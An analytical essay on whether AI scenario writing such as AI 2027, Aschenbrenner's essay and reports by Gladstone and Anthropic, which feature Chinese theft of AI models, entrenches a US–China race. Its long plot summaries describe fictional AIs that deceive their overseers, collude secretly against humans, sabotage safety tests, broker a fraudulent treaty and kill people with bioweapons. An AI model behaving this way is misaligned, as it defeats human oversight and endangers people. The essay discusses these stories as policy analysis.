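# Do AI scenarios in which China steals American models entrench a US–China race?

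## What happens in these scenarios, and what exactly do critics object to?

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) tells a month-by-month story of how AI might overtake humans within a few years. In the February 2027 chapter, Chinese spies steal the leading American AI company's best model, the US president orders cyberattacks in response, and both countries move military forces around Taiwan. Several other widely read texts also make a rival's theft of AI models or secrets a turning point or a main premise. We call all of these texts "theft-centered scenarios." Critics object that such stories take a race between the United States and China for granted and help bring it about.

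The spies steal a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI system, by copying a large file from the owner's computers. RAND, an American research organization that works on security questions, describes weights as the variables that represent everything a model has learned. Weight theft matters because whoever has the weights and enough chips can run the system without paying to train it. In distillation, which often comes up in the same debates, one company trains its own model on the answers of another company's model, copying some of its abilities without access to the weights.

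A stolen model has limited uses. Banerjee, in the blog post *Why Steal Model Weights?*, doubts that a state such as Russia could make money by selling access to one, because it lacks the chips and scale to match the original owner's prices. He also expects a thief to learn little about AI research from the weights alone. In *AI 2027*, the thief benefits by using the model to do AI research. Agent-2, the stolen model, triples the speed at which its American owner improves algorithms, and a rival with a copy can use it for the same work.

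*AI 2027* is a scenario forecast, a detailed, dated story of a future its writers consider plausible but not certain. The lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, left OpenAI in 2024 and founded the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit. He wrote the story with Eli Lifland, a top-ranked competitive forecaster, Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean, and the blogger Scott Alexander rewrote it to make it livelier. They started from the present and worked out what would happen next, one period at a time, until they reached an ending, then scrapped the draft and started over. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises (wargames in which players act out a crisis through discussion) and comments from more than 100 people, according to the *AI 2027* website. They write there that their goal is accurate prediction and that the story is "not a recommendation or exhortation."

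The group does not claim much certainty and compares its task to predicting how a third world war would go. When the story came out, its writers thought 2027 was the most likely year for AI of this kind, though their median dates were somewhat later. They consider the chapters up to the end of 2026 much better grounded than the rest, because for those years they could extend existing trends in computing power, algorithms and test scores. The theft happens just after that period. The trends are also technical, so they can't be used to predict whether China's leader will nationalize an industry.

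### The plot up to August 2027

In the story, the fictional American company OpenBrain leads its domestic competitors by three to nine months, and its Chinese counterpart is DeepCent. OpenBrain concentrates on models that speed up AI research, and by early 2026 they make its algorithmic progress 50 percent faster. Its executives realize that China could get nearly the same boost by stealing the model, Agent-1. At this point, OpenBrain's security would stop only low-priority attacks by capable hackers, and the company is far from being able to keep out a determined state.

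China becomes a serious contender in mid-2026. Export controls have left it with about 12 percent of the world's AI computing power, from a mix of smuggled, older and domestic chips, and DeepCent trails OpenBrain by about six months. The General Secretary of the Communist Party has preferred manufacturing to software and avoided a big AI push, but hawks in the party change his mind. He begins to nationalize AI research. Companies have to share their findings, the best researchers gradually merge into a collective under DeepCent, and a giant data center goes up at the Tianwan nuclear power plant. The collective now uses almost half of the country's AI computing power, and more than 80 percent of new chips go to the Tianwan site. Some party members already discuss blockading or invading Taiwan to cancel out the West's advantage in chips.

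Chinese algorithms are falling behind too, so the intelligence agencies turn to theft. They have long stolen algorithmic secrets from OpenBrain. The weights are harder to steal, and the agencies think they can do it perhaps once, because OpenBrain will notice and tighten its security. They can take Agent-1 now or wait for a better model, but by then OpenBrain may have made the theft impossible.

China decides to wait before stealing a model. In January 2027 OpenBrain has Agent-2 but does not release it, and its safety team finds that the model might be able to survive and copy itself if it escaped. About 200 employees and 50 government officials know its full abilities. Several spies work on the project, often people whom Beijing can coerce because they have family in China. In February OpenBrain shows the model to the US government. Defense officials want it for cyberwarfare, someone suggests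 nationalizing the company, and the president settles for stricter security terms in a contract.

The terms come too late to prevent the theft. Using an insider's access, the attackers copy the weights out in small pieces in under two hours. A monitoring program detects the unusual traffic, and OpenBrain alerts the White House. There are clear signs that a state was responsible. Russia also tries to steal the weights but fails.

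The president then authorizes cyberattacks on DeepCent, but they do little damage because China has cut its main site off from outside networks. Both governments reposition forces around Taiwan to show that they are serious. Military and intelligence staff join OpenBrain's security team. In May, a new rule requires everyone who works on the company's models to have a security clearance. OpenBrain sidelines or fires some foreigners and some people with suspect political views. It does the same to some AI safety sympathizers, for fear that they might become whistleblowers.

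By August the White House believes that it must keep developing stronger AI or lose catastrophically to China. It tightens chip export restrictions again and wiretaps OpenBrain's employees, which catches the last spy. It also draws up plans to take the data centers of trailing American companies, if needed, and give them to OpenBrain, which would raise the company's share of world computing power from 20 to 50 percent. The Pentagon is to plan physical strikes on Chinese data centers as a final option. China is now only two months behind, but it has 10 percent of the world's computing power against 70 percent for all American companies, and DeepCent moves at half OpenBrain's pace. The doves in Beijing suggest trying harder to steal the weights again. The hawks want action against Taiwan, whose factories still make most American AI chips. Chinese overtures about an arms control treaty lead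 nowhere. The story later splits into a "race" ending and a "slowdown" ending.

The AI Futures Project explains in its own list of takeaways that the theft shortens the American lead, and that a short lead pushes the United States to press on despite signs that its AI has developed goals of its own. The plot depends on a rival close enough to frighten Washington, and without the theft, China's shortage of chips would tend to leave it further behind. The group uses the same device in another story, *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, where DeepCent lags more than six months behind until Chinese hackers steal Agent-2.

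### Four claims inside one objection

Race framing describes AI development as a contest between states that one side wins and the other loses. Graylin's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* summarizes the version current in Washington, which holds that the two countries are competing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI, a system at least as good as the most competent humans at most mental tasks), that the first to build it gains a permanent advantage, and that the only rational course is to speed up American development while denying China chips. Graylin accepts that the competition is real but thinks key parts of this account need closer examination.

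The supposed prize of the race is a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to let its holder dominate every rival. The usual route to it is superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms the best humans at virtually every intellectual task. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) explains why the mere possibility of such a lead is dangerous. If AI systems can speed up their own improvement, a state might pull far ahead very quickly, so each state has reason to fear the other's head start whatever the other intends. The AI Futures Project shares this premise. It expects the leading country to gain such an advantage by default, and the race to end in war, a deal or effective surrender.

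Much of the published criticism attacks race framing in general. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, an article of May 2026, follows it through newspaper advertisements, lobbying campaigns and government plans. The article covers *Situational Awareness*, the 2024 essay in which Leopold Aschenbrenner, like Anthropic in its later scenarios for 2028, argues for an American victory. It never mentions *AI 2027*. Anyone who turns this criticism against *AI 2027* has to be specific about what is wrong with the story, and there are four separate things one might mean:

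1. The plot presumes rivalry between the United States and China.
2. The presumption is inaccurate.
3. Telling the story makes a race more likely.
4. The story favors hawkish policy over cooperation.

Whether a story is accurate and whether it does harm are separate questions. A story might do harm even if the rivalry it presumes is real, and an inaccurate story might be harmless because nobody in power acts on it.

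Kokotajlo and colleagues assume that China joins the race once America has pulled ahead, which is a narrower premise than rivalry from the start and harder to dismiss. In the chapter for late 2025, before any Chinese official has done anything, OpenBrain already wants to win "twin arms races" against China and against its American competitors. That looks like a presumption of rivalry, but China is reluctant at first, and its leader commits himself only when hawks persuade him that he can no longer ignore the race. Readers can check how far the plot presumes rivalry by looking at the points where the characters could have chosen otherwise, above all the failed treaty overtures. A record of the 25 tabletop exercises would also help. If players who were free to cooperate seldom did, the rivalry has some support beyond the writers' own expectations, though players bring expectations too.

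Critics are most confident when they dispute the scenarios' accuracy about China. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes a blunt argument that a race needs at least two competitors who are trying to win, that the strong form of race talk comes almost entirely from the West, and that the existing AGI race is between companies based mostly in the United States. Rendall and colleagues are more careful and write that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. *AI 2027* can be checked against events because it dates the centralization of Chinese AI to mid-2026. Transformer reported that Beijing had made no concerted move to centralize computing power, but the article appeared shortly before that date, so it cannot settle the matter alone. Budgets, official plans and the actual locations of chips would also be relevant evidence.

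A government could steal models without racing to reach superintelligence first, or race without stealing, so claims of theft need different evidence from claims of a race. That evidence includes court cases, incident reports and company disclosures, and it matters whether these concern weights, algorithmic secrets or distillation.

The objection that telling such stories does harm predates these scenarios. Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI race for strategic advantage*, considered the risks of both the race narrative and an actual race, including corner-cutting on safety and a greater chance of conflict. The fear is that the forecast will be self-fulfilling, becoming more likely to come true because people believe it and act on it. The size of this risk depends on the two countries' situation. In a trust dilemma, each side prefers mutual restraint but will race if it expects the other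 to, so a story that raises this expectation can lead both into a race that neither wanted. If both sides would race regardless, the story could change little in this way. If Rendall and colleagues are right about China, such stories could still provoke a race, which makes the objection more serious.

Evidence on this point is hard to get. Ideally, researchers would know what officials in Washington and Beijing believed about each other before and after such stories circulated, and whether their decisions changed with those beliefs.

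In the last of the four claims, "hawkish policy" means measures meant to strengthen one country against the other. A story could promote such policy through securitization, the term scholars of international relations use for presenting an issue as a threat to survival so that extraordinary measures seem justified. Securitization can succeed whether or not the threat is real. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) attributes effects of this sort to arms-race talk, which it says holds back regulation at home and leaves international initiatives with little more than declarations. A text on the website of CISS, a center for security studies at Tsinghua University in Beijing, makes the related complaint that anyone who proposes cooperation in a supposed race seems to be giving ground.

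Race framing has been used to support different policies, however. According to Transformer, the Biden administration concluded from it that America should keep advanced chips from China, while Trump officials have used it to argue for spreading American hardware and software as widely as possible. Hawkish language appearing alongside hawkish policy is therefore weak evidence that one caused the other. Better evidence would link a particular scenario to a particular law, order or budget. It would also count the readers who instead called for a verified slowdown, an agreement to develop AI more slowly in which each side can check that the other complies. Kokotajlo's own group recommended one in July 2026, in *AI 2040: Plan A*.

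## Is AI 2027 a warning about a race or an argument for winning one?

*AI 2027* has two endings. In one, the United States keeps racing and AI kills everyone. In the other, it slows down, repairs its AI and ends up controlling most of the world. The text therefore supports reading the story both as a warning against racing and as an argument for winning.

### The case against the story

Critics who read AI 2027 as an argument for winning the race point first to how much of the plot depends on China. Chapters have titles such as "China Wakes Up" and "China Steals Agent-2," and the American characters act mostly out of fear of DeepCent. OpenBrain's American competitors have no names and little influence on events, although in mid-2026 they trail it by about as much as DeepCent does. If the point is that competition makes developers careless, another American company could have filled DeepCent's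 role. The theft sets DeepCent apart by helping it draw close to OpenBrain by August 2027, when the other American companies are only approaching the level OpenBrain had reached in January.

The more serious complaint is that only the American AI is ever aligned, meaning that it pursues the goals its developers intended. The Chinese AI is misaligned in both endings, whereas the American AI is aligned in one of them. The only good future in the story is therefore one in which an American company builds the better AI, so a reader who cares about safety has reason to hope, as a nationalist does, that America wins. AI 2027 could have included a branch in which Chinese researchers slow down and align their model while the Americans rush ahead.

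Some of the wording in AI 2027 makes matters worse. In the January 2027 chapter, the people who know what Agent-2 can do include "legions of CCP [Chinese Communist Party] spies" who have infiltrated OpenBrain for years. The footnote to that sentence is much milder, mentioning only "several" spies and describing them as often coerced. The group that knows is so small that it could hardly include legions of spies, but anyone who skips the footnotes will remember that phrase. The later purge of staff doesn't vindicate suspicion of Chinese employees, because the one spy who remains after it is not a Chinese national.

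AI 2027 has the American public turn against OpenBrain in October 2027. Chinese and Russian propaganda bots, used for years to try to set Americans against AI, add to the backlash. This detail is odd in a story meant to encourage caution, since it gives officials a reason to dismiss protesters as dupes of a foreign power.

Whenever a character in AI 2027 proposes slowing down, someone points out that DeepCent is close behind. In September, for example, the safety team wants to shelve a suspicious model, and the narrator remarks that a pause by America alone could give China the lead and "control over the future." Critics think officials who have to choose between pausing and beating China will always choose the latter, so a writer who wants a pause shouldn't present the choice that way.

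Some critics go further and see the influence of OpenAI, Kokotajlo's former employer, which OpenBrain resembles. In one ending the government closes competing projects and sells their computers to OpenBrain, a large benefit to the company. Most of these critics suspect that Kokotajlo absorbed OpenAI's view of the world during his years there, not that he is lying on its behalf. But he refused to sign its non-disparagement agreement, at the risk of losing his equity, and he has campaigned for stricter oversight of AI companies. His motives wouldn't settle the question anyway, because a sincere writer can still write a story that makes one side look good.

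### The denials inside the story

The writers answer the charge directly in a footnote on the *AI 2027* website. They say that people sometimes mix prediction with recommendation, hoping the prediction will fulfill itself, but insist that they are not doing this. They add, "we hope that what we depict does not come to pass."

Reboot's *the future is constructed not predicted* objects that this sentence sits in a footnote inside an information box, while the story itself reads as though events were more or less inevitable. It asks why, if the writers really want to avoid this future, they don't draw attention to the points where people could change it. That is a fair question about emphasis, since the story does contain such points but readers have to look for them.

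AI 2027 repeats the denial at greater length in two appendices. The AI Futures Project says it wrote the race ending first, based on what seemed most plausible. It then wrote the slowdown ending from the same starting point, based on what would most likely leave humans in control. It approves of the decision to slow down but not of many other choices in either ending, and promises policy recommendations that will be "quite different." The slowdown ending is its best guess at how the world might muddle through with luck, hard work on alignment and decent people winning power struggles. The group adds that Anthropic and OpenAI seem to be aiming for something similar, and asks them to publish their own scenarios.

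On this account, the slowdown ending is more a description of the companies' plan than a proposal. But the introduction calls it "a more hopeful way things could end," and most people will remember it as the ending to aim for.

Alexander, who helped the AI Futures Project with the writing, has given an example of how *AI 2027* is meant to work as a warning. One decision in the plot is to let models reason in "neuralese," streams of numbers that people can't read, instead of in written words. He hoped that researchers facing the same choice would remember it as the decision that doomed humanity in the story. A president considering a Chinese treaty offer might likewise remember the story, if he has read the race ending.

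### The race ending

AI 2027 splits into its two endings in October 2027. OpenBrain's newest model, Agent-4, is better at AI research than any human, and the safety team has found signs that it is working against the company. Someone leaks the team's memo to the New York Times. European leaders hold summits to demand a pause, and India, Israel, Russia and China join in. The American tech industry and intelligence agencies insist that America is in an arms race and has to be first, but Congress doesn't believe them. An Oversight Committee of company leaders and government officials has to decide whether to keep using Agent-4. Worried researchers ask it to stop. Others reply that the evidence is inconclusive and that China's DeepCent is only two months behind.

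In the race ending, the committee votes 6–4 to carry on. Agent-4 designs the next model, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4 instead of OpenBrain. Agent-5 then works to gain the committee's trust, partly by claiming that it can carry out untraceable cyberattacks on China and win the arms race outright. The committee is delighted and gives it more autonomy.

By November, DeepCent is three months behind and China's leader is desperate for a slowdown. He realizes that American AI could soon be able to bring down his government, and Chinese safety researchers have also frightened him with evidence of misalignment. He offers "unprecedented concessions" in return for a treaty to pause, and most Americans want to negotiate. OpenBrain's leaders ask the president, "Why stop when we are winning?" and the president nods.

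This passage supports the warning reading better than any other. The Chinese leader is the one who takes AI safety seriously, and the American president, because his country is ahead, turns down an offer that might have saved everyone. His refusal fits a pattern that began in August, when American diplomats considered what an arms control treaty might look like and whether the two countries could halt research together if an AI went rogue. They knew that large data centers are hard to hide and that nuclear treaties offered a starting point. The US government still preferred to increase its own lead, and China's overtures "lead nowhere."

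In 2028, Agent-5 convinces the American military that China is using AI to build terrifying new weapons, and the Chinese AIs make the same argument in Beijing. Both governments respond by handing more of their armed forces and factories over to AI. The AIs on both sides are misaligned and have secretly agreed to support each other against humans. A year later, the AIs propose a peace in which both countries replace them with a jointly designed successor, Consensus-1. It is supposed to want America and China to flourish, but it inherits the goals of the AIs that designed it. In mid-2030, it releases biological weapons in major cities, kills most people within hours and sends drones after the survivors.

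America is ahead throughout this ending and gains nothing from its lead. A hawk could object that misalignment kills everyone, not racing. But the committee had evidence of misalignment in October and went ahead largely because China was close, so in this plot racing is part of the cause. The ending also portrays threat inflation as dangerous, since the generals who believe the reports of Chinese weapons are doing what a hostile AI wants.

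### The slowdown ending

In the slowdown ending, the same committee votes 6–4 the other way. OpenBrain brings in outside experts, catches Agent-4 lying and shuts it down. It spends October training a replacement, Safer-1, which reasons in plain English that people can read. Safer-1 is much weaker, speeding up AI research about 20 times, compared with 70 for Agent-4. By December, DeepCent has caught up.

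The president has meanwhile made up for the loss with computing power. He carries out a version of the August plan under the Defense Production Act, which lets presidents direct private industry for national defense. OpenBrain's five leading competitors close their advanced AI projects, and OpenBrain buys most of their computing power. It now has five times as much computing power as DeepCent, and by February 2028 it is ahead again. So the fear that a pause would hand the future to China turns out to be wrong, at least for a country with this many chips.

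Now China fears it will never catch up. It wants a mutual slowdown and considers going to war if it can't get one. Diplomats discuss a complete pause, a joint research project and an international regulator. Both countries have worked on ways to enforce a deal, and the AI Futures Project describes several in an appendix. For example, inspectors could confirm that chips are switched off, or devices attached to the chips could report what the chips are doing. A few hidden data centers wouldn't matter much at first, because research with 5 percent of the former computing power would go only about 5 percent as fast. But neither government wants to look as if it is giving in, and neither is convinced that the technology would detect cheating. The talks produce nothing, and the United States tightens its export controls.

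In January 2028, OpenBrain's new model, Safer-2, is transparent and aligned. DeepCent suspects that its own model is misaligned in much the same way Agent-4 was, but it can't slow down without falling further behind. DeepCent also has less alignment expertise than OpenBrain had the previous August. Party leaders pick a quick method that sounds promising, and it fails.

Little in AI 2027's explanation for misaligned Chinese AI is specific to China. DeepCent makes the same mistake that OpenBrain makes in the other ending, under the same pressure. The critics have described the pattern correctly, but in the plot it is caused by the race, not by nationality. They could still ask why AI 2027 makes China the country that is behind.

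The president gets another chance to make a deal in February. Safer-3, by now better than top human experts at almost every mental task, describes three strategies to him. He can do nothing and let China overtake America, race until America can crush China, at the risk of nuclear war, or agree to a compromise that gives each side most of what it wants and leaves more time to make AI safe. He chooses to race, under the slogan "We win, they lose," which a footnote credits to the investor Marc Andreessen. American cyberattacks are already slowing Chinese research by 40 percent. In April some people beg for more time to check that the next model, Safer-4, is aligned. They don't get it, because DeepCent is too close, and the ending is good only because Safer-4 turns out to be aligned.

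The two countries hold another summit in June, with AI advising both delegations. The Americans warn that China's latest model, DeepCent-2, is probably misaligned and offer to prove it if they can examine its weights. The Chinese suspect a trick and refuse, but agree to run tests that Safer-4 has designed. They have older Chinese models build and run the tests, and DeepCent-2 passes. The Americans suspect that DeepCent-2 has sabotaged the tests, and the talks stall.

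In July, DeepCent-2 makes Safer-4 an offer without China's knowledge. It admits that it doesn't care about China and asks what it would get for betraying the country. The two AIs agree to divide the resources of outer space according to each side's strength, which gives Safer-4 most of them. They also draft a decoy treaty for the public, under which both countries will replace their chips with new ones that can run only a jointly designed AI. That AI will enforce the treaty and, secretly, the real bargain. DeepCent-2 tells Beijing only about the decoy, while Safer-4 tells the White House everything.

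Two years later, pro-democracy protests break out in China, and the party's AI systems sabotage its attempts to suppress the protests. A bloodless, drone-assisted coup follows, and then elections. Countries join a world government "under United Nations branding but obvious US control," and people set out to settle the solar system.

This ending is the critics' best evidence. The American president turns down a compromise, races, goes along with deceiving a treaty partner and ends up with nearly everything, and the narrator greets the result as the dawn of a new age. The scenario contains some signs of unease, but they concern who rules America rather than what America has done to China. The government runs a surveillance system that "some would call dystopian," and an appendix leaves open whether the small committee in charge of the AI gives up its power or keeps it forever.

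Human attempts at restraint fail five times across the story: the August overtures, the October summits, the November concessions, the December talks and the June summit. Washington is responsible for more of these failures than Beijing. AIs produce the only two treaties that go through, and both are frauds. Readers can easily conclude that refusing to negotiate is dangerous, but they could just as easily conclude that negotiating is useless, because they never see two governments reach an honest agreement that holds.

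### What the writers replied in 2025

Early public debate about AI 2027 was mostly about its accuracy. In a blog post a few weeks after publication, the AI Futures Project acknowledged that many people doubted its prediction that the United States would beat China. The host of the YouTube channel AI Explained thought it had underestimated China's chances of matching or overtaking America. Another commentator, Max Harms, expected China neither to fall clearly behind nor to "wake up" to a need to catch up, which would remove the motive for the theft. The group called many of his objections good but did not answer this one in its brief reply.

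One remark in that post does suggest that the group sympathized with the hawks, at least on chips. The group saw the Trump administration's move to stop China from getting Nvidia's H20 chips as a sign that officials could sometimes take advice from smart people. It was still only considering whether to work on policy recommendations, so readers in the spring of 2025 had a detailed account of the danger and little on how to avoid it.

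The AI Futures Project defended the prediction more fully in *Why America Wins*, a 2025 post. The group denies cheering for anyone, though the title may suggest otherwise. The post argues that strength in AI depends on how much computing power a single project can use. In the scenario, China has 15 percent of the world's computing power and puts 10 percentage points of that into one national project. The leading American company had 10 to 15 percent when the group was writing and might have 15 to 20 percent in 2026 and 2027. That would give the company one and a half to two times as much as China's project, which the group calls a modest lead. If China concentrated its chips more effectively, it could catch up or move ahead.

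AI 2027 casts China as the country that is behind because it is short of chips, not because of the merits of either government. In the story, American export controls are one reason for the shortage. The shortage keeps DeepCent behind, and because it is behind, DeepCent doesn't dare slow down to fix its AI. The plot therefore implies, though AI 2027 doesn't say so, that American policy helps create the misaligned rival America fears, which is awkward for hawks.

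Some critics instead blame the style. They think Alexander made the text more entertaining but let the spy thriller distract from the message about safety. But in *Introducing AI 2027*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Alexander says he volunteered part-time and takes no credit for the forecast or even for most of the writing. If so, the rivalry with China was part of the forecast from the beginning, and a duller version would have included it too.

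Kokotajlo also defended the story's politics in a forum comment, describing the government in *AI 2027* as incompetent and captured by corporate lobbyists. He said the group was working on a branch in which a competent government takes charge. The story fits that description. In February 2027, the president's advisers, who are tech industry leaders, talk him out of nationalizing OpenBrain, and in November the company's executives persuade him to reject the Chinese offer.

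Kokotajlo gave his longest answer in September 2025, in an interview for the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a career-advice organization (Rodriguez, 2025, *Daniel Kokotajlo on AI 2027*). He called Chinese theft of a leading American model "quite plausible" and said that security staff at AI companies assume Chinese agents are already inside. He also said that the two countries hack each other constantly. People at the companies tell him, he said, that they will build superintelligence before China does and then beat China. He said that *AI 2027* shows what beating China might look like, and that "we can hope that it's not going to materialise." According to Rodriguez's summary, Kokotajlo regards even the slowdown ending as a "terrifying path" and not something to aim for.

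He wants an agreement between the two countries that doesn't depend on goodwill, because he expects little of it. Each side would track the other's chips and, with better technology, check whether they are training new AI or just running existing systems. He thinks leaders on both sides would often want such a deal and that the main obstacle is fear that the other side would secretly cheat. On this view, the race is a trust dilemma, and people who see it that way have good reason to look for ways to verify a deal.

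If there is no deal, Kokotajlo expects superintelligent AI to tell leaders that falling behind would threaten their country's existence, and he expects them to mobilize as if for war. A commenter on the interview doubted this, writing that leaders have called AI vital for years without acting as though their survival depended on it, and that a superintelligent adviser might well urge cooperation. In the story, Safer-3 does include a deal among the options it presents, but the president doesn't take it.

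### Intention, text and readers

The intent behind *AI 2027* is fairly clear. The scenario itself disowns both of its endings, Kokotajlo argued for a verified agreement within months of its publication, and the group later devoted *AI 2040: Plan A* to such an agreement. *AI 2027* could still help people who argue for winning the race.

AI 2027 is a poor argument for racing as fast as possible, because winning doesn't save anyone in the race ending. It is a better argument for having a lead and using it to work on safety, because America's enormous supply of chips is the only reason it can stop in the slowdown ending. Someone who accepts this will want strict security against theft, and perhaps tighter export controls, for reasons unrelated to any dislike of China. That conclusion is more hawkish than Kokotajlo's, but the plot supports it at least as well as it supports his.

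Almost a million people visited the AI 2027 website in the first few weeks, and Vice President JD Vance has read the story. The site's design probably influenced some readers. A green button leads to the slowdown ending and a red one to the race ending, which makes the slowdown look like advice whatever the appendices say. An official who took it as advice would pool the country's computing power in one project, bring in outside oversight and keep trying to defeat China.

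Recorded reactions to AI 2027 vary with the reader. Liron Shapiro, a podcast host who is even more worried about near-term AI than the writers are, praised it as a masterpiece. The host of AI Explained read it partly as a prediction about which country would come out ahead, and Chinese readers have complained of bias. All of them had strong opinions about AI before reading the story, so their reactions are weak evidence of whether it changed anyone's mind.

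## What of the authors who do want America to win?

*AI 2027* can be defended as an attempt to prevent the race it describes. That defense doesn't work for the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, the firm Gladstone AI or the AI company Anthropic, because all three openly recommend that the United States stay ahead of China. They also cite Chinese theft, or something close to it, as a reason to act now.

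### Aschenbrenner and the secrets of the labs

Aschenbrenner worked on OpenAI's Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI smarter than people. In June 2024 he published *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page essay predicting AGI by about 2027 and superintelligence soon after. Axios (2024), in *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"*, called it speculative but useful as a summary of what senior people in Silicon Valley were saying.

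He begins his case for an American lead with war, arguing in the chapter *The free world must prevail* that billions of automated scientists could make a century of military progress in less than a decade. He compares this to the Gulf War of 1991, when a coalition with weapons 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's destroyed the world's fourth-largest army in 100 hours of ground fighting and lost 292 people. He thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive, and might even let a country find and disable its enemy's nuclear weapons.

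Leopold Aschenbrenner writes that China's way to compete is to "outbuild the US and steal the algorithms." He thinks it can already make good enough chips, and in ten years it has added about as much electricity capacity as the whole United States has. That leaves algorithms as the main American advantage. In *Lock down the labs*, he estimates that the secrets American companies will discover on the way to AGI could be worth as much as 10 to 100 times more computing power. By comparison, he guesses that export controls raise Chinese companies' computing costs about threefold. Thousands of people know the most important secrets, and one of them could explain a key recipe in an hour-long call. He predicted that American companies would leak the crucial breakthroughs to China within 12 to 24 months.

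The weights become important later. He says stealing GPT-4 would have done China little good, but a stolen model that could do AI research, like the one in *AI 2027*, would wipe out the American lead even if China had been far behind. He fears both countries would then rush ahead without time to make their AI safe.

He therefore wants companies to first match the security of secretive trading firms. Later, with government help, they would need isolated data centers and constant monitoring of researchers. He accepts that this would slow research, but would rather America move at 90 percent speed and keep its discoveries than move at full speed and lose them all. In *The Project*, he predicts that the government will be in charge of AGI development by 2027 or 2028, and that discovering Chinese spies could well trigger the takeover. He says his main claim is descriptive, but he also calls such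 a project the only sane option.

Aschenbrenner considers an international safety treaty "fanciful" because a few months of secret work on AI might give a cheater a permanent advantage. When the United States and the Soviet Union cut their nuclear arsenals in the 1980s, by contrast, each kept thousands of warheads, so neither could gain much by cheating. He wants America to build a lead of about two years and use part of it for safety, for example by pausing for six months at a dangerous moment. Once America was clearly going to win, it would offer China a share of the benefits and a promise to leave it alone if China accepted safety rules and limits on the spread of superintelligence.

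The timing of this offer is the weakest part of Aschenbrenner's plan. A country that expects to lose permanently has the strongest reason to attack the winner's data centers, and he expects the incentives for a first strike to be "tremendous." China would also have to trust a guarantee from a country that could soon disarm it. In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, China considers war at about the same stage.

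### Gladstone's case for security first

Some people in national security think America has no lead. For *America's Superintelligence Project*, a Gladstone AI report, Harris and Harris (2025) interviewed more than 100 specialists, including intelligence professionals, former special forces operators and researchers at leading AI companies. They conclude that all the leading American companies are "almost certainly CCP-penetrated." Insiders told them that foreign states were regularly stealing the weights of leading models. One researcher passed on a joke that the researcher's own company was the leading Chinese AI lab, because spies probably saw everything it did.

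American intelligence agencies can't freely spy on American companies, but China's can, so the Chinese military might learn of a breakthrough in California before the Pentagon does. Harris and Harris fear that China will wait until an American company is close to superintelligence, steal its model, sabotage its data centers and finish the work alone. After touring a data center with former special forces operators, they estimated that attackers could shut down a $2 billion facility for more than six months for $20,000 to $30,000.

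They recommend that the United States first delay China's progress, then secure its own research, and only then continue toward superintelligence. They expect that securing the research will require new data centers, because early research suggests that existing ones can't be made secure enough. Delaying China would include offensive operations against Chinese AI projects. They admit that this could lead to escalation, but argue that building what amounts to a superweapon will provoke rivals anyway.

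The risk of theft is a poor argument for simply going faster. If every American discovery leaks, faster American research also speeds up China's, as Harris and Harris acknowledge. Someone who wants America to win and believes their report should want to hold back the most advanced work until it is secure.

Harris and Harris report that none of the national security professionals they spoke to takes cooperation with China or Russia seriously. They mention Russia's violations of a treaty on medium-range missiles and China's refusal to discuss its nuclear buildup. But they still leave room for diplomacy. They would like an American project to support technology for enforcing treaties without trust, such as tamper-proof monitoring on chips, though they think this is years away. They also want better intelligence on Chinese AI, partly because the United States might then be able to avoid building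 superintelligence if nobody knew how to control it.

Much of their evidence is impossible to check because they blacked out long passages and most of their witnesses are anonymous. The public cases they cite, such as a former Google engineer who stole AI trade secrets and Chinese hackers who targeted OpenAI's staff, show that spies are interested in these companies, but not that spies are inside all of them.

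### Anthropic's smugglers and copied answers

In May 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published *2028*, which describes two futures that depend on what American policymakers do now. Chinese companies keep up by obtaining restricted American chips and distilling American models. Neither future involves weight theft.

The argument begins with computing power, which Anthropic considers the most important ingredient of AI. Anthropic cites an estimate that the Chinese chipmaker Huawei will produce only 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and 2 percent in 2027. A company with more computing power can run more experiments, find better algorithms and, increasingly, use its AI to build the next one. A lead in chips should therefore grow into a lead in the rest of AI development.

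Yet Chinese models are only several months behind. Anthropic attributes this to Chinese companies finding ways around the restrictions. Some smuggle chips, and American prosecutors have charged three people with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. Others use data centers in Southeast Asia, because American export law covers the sale of chips but not remote access to them. Chinese companies also distill American models through thousands of fraudulent accounts, though people disagree about how much of their progress comes from this.

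In Anthropic's first scenario, the United States blocks these routes and its models are 12 to 24 months ahead by 2028. China can't match America's 2028 models until 2029 or 2030, and democracies set the rules for AI in the meantime. In the second, the routes stay open and China remains a few months behind. It puts AI to use faster than America does, sells cheap systems abroad and strengthens its surveillance and hacking. To bring about the first scenario, Anthropic asks for stricter chip controls, action against distillation and support for exports of American AI. It also suggests a law to clarify that "distillation attacks" are illegal, although it already calls them industrial espionage, which suggests that they are.

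Anthropic and Aschenbrenner disagree about what holds China back. Aschenbrenner thought China could manage with older chips and that secrets mattered more, which would mean that chip controls achieve little while AI companies leak those secrets. Anthropic says that talent, data and algorithms are irrelevant without enough computing power, which would make a stolen algorithm less useful to China than Aschenbrenner feared. Each may be partly right, but we can't accept both arguments in full.

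Anthropic also supports talks with Chinese experts on AI safety, and says the talks are most likely to succeed if America has a large lead. There is a good case for this, because in a close race companies have reason to skip safety tests and governments have reason to avoid regulation. With a lead of a year or two, America could take more care, and it would have something to bargain with. Anthropic adds that only 3 of 13 top Chinese AI companies had published any safety test results as of 2025. An American government center found that one DeepSeek model complied with 94 percent of openly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to get around its safeguards, compared with 8 percent for American models.

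But even with America ahead, several American companies compete at the frontier in Anthropic's good scenario, so each still has reason to hurry. Aschenbrenner wrote that Western companies would have to coordinate before they could use their lead to work on safety, and this was one of his reasons for wanting a government project. None of Anthropic's three requests would make the companies coordinate.

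### How quickly does AI change national power?

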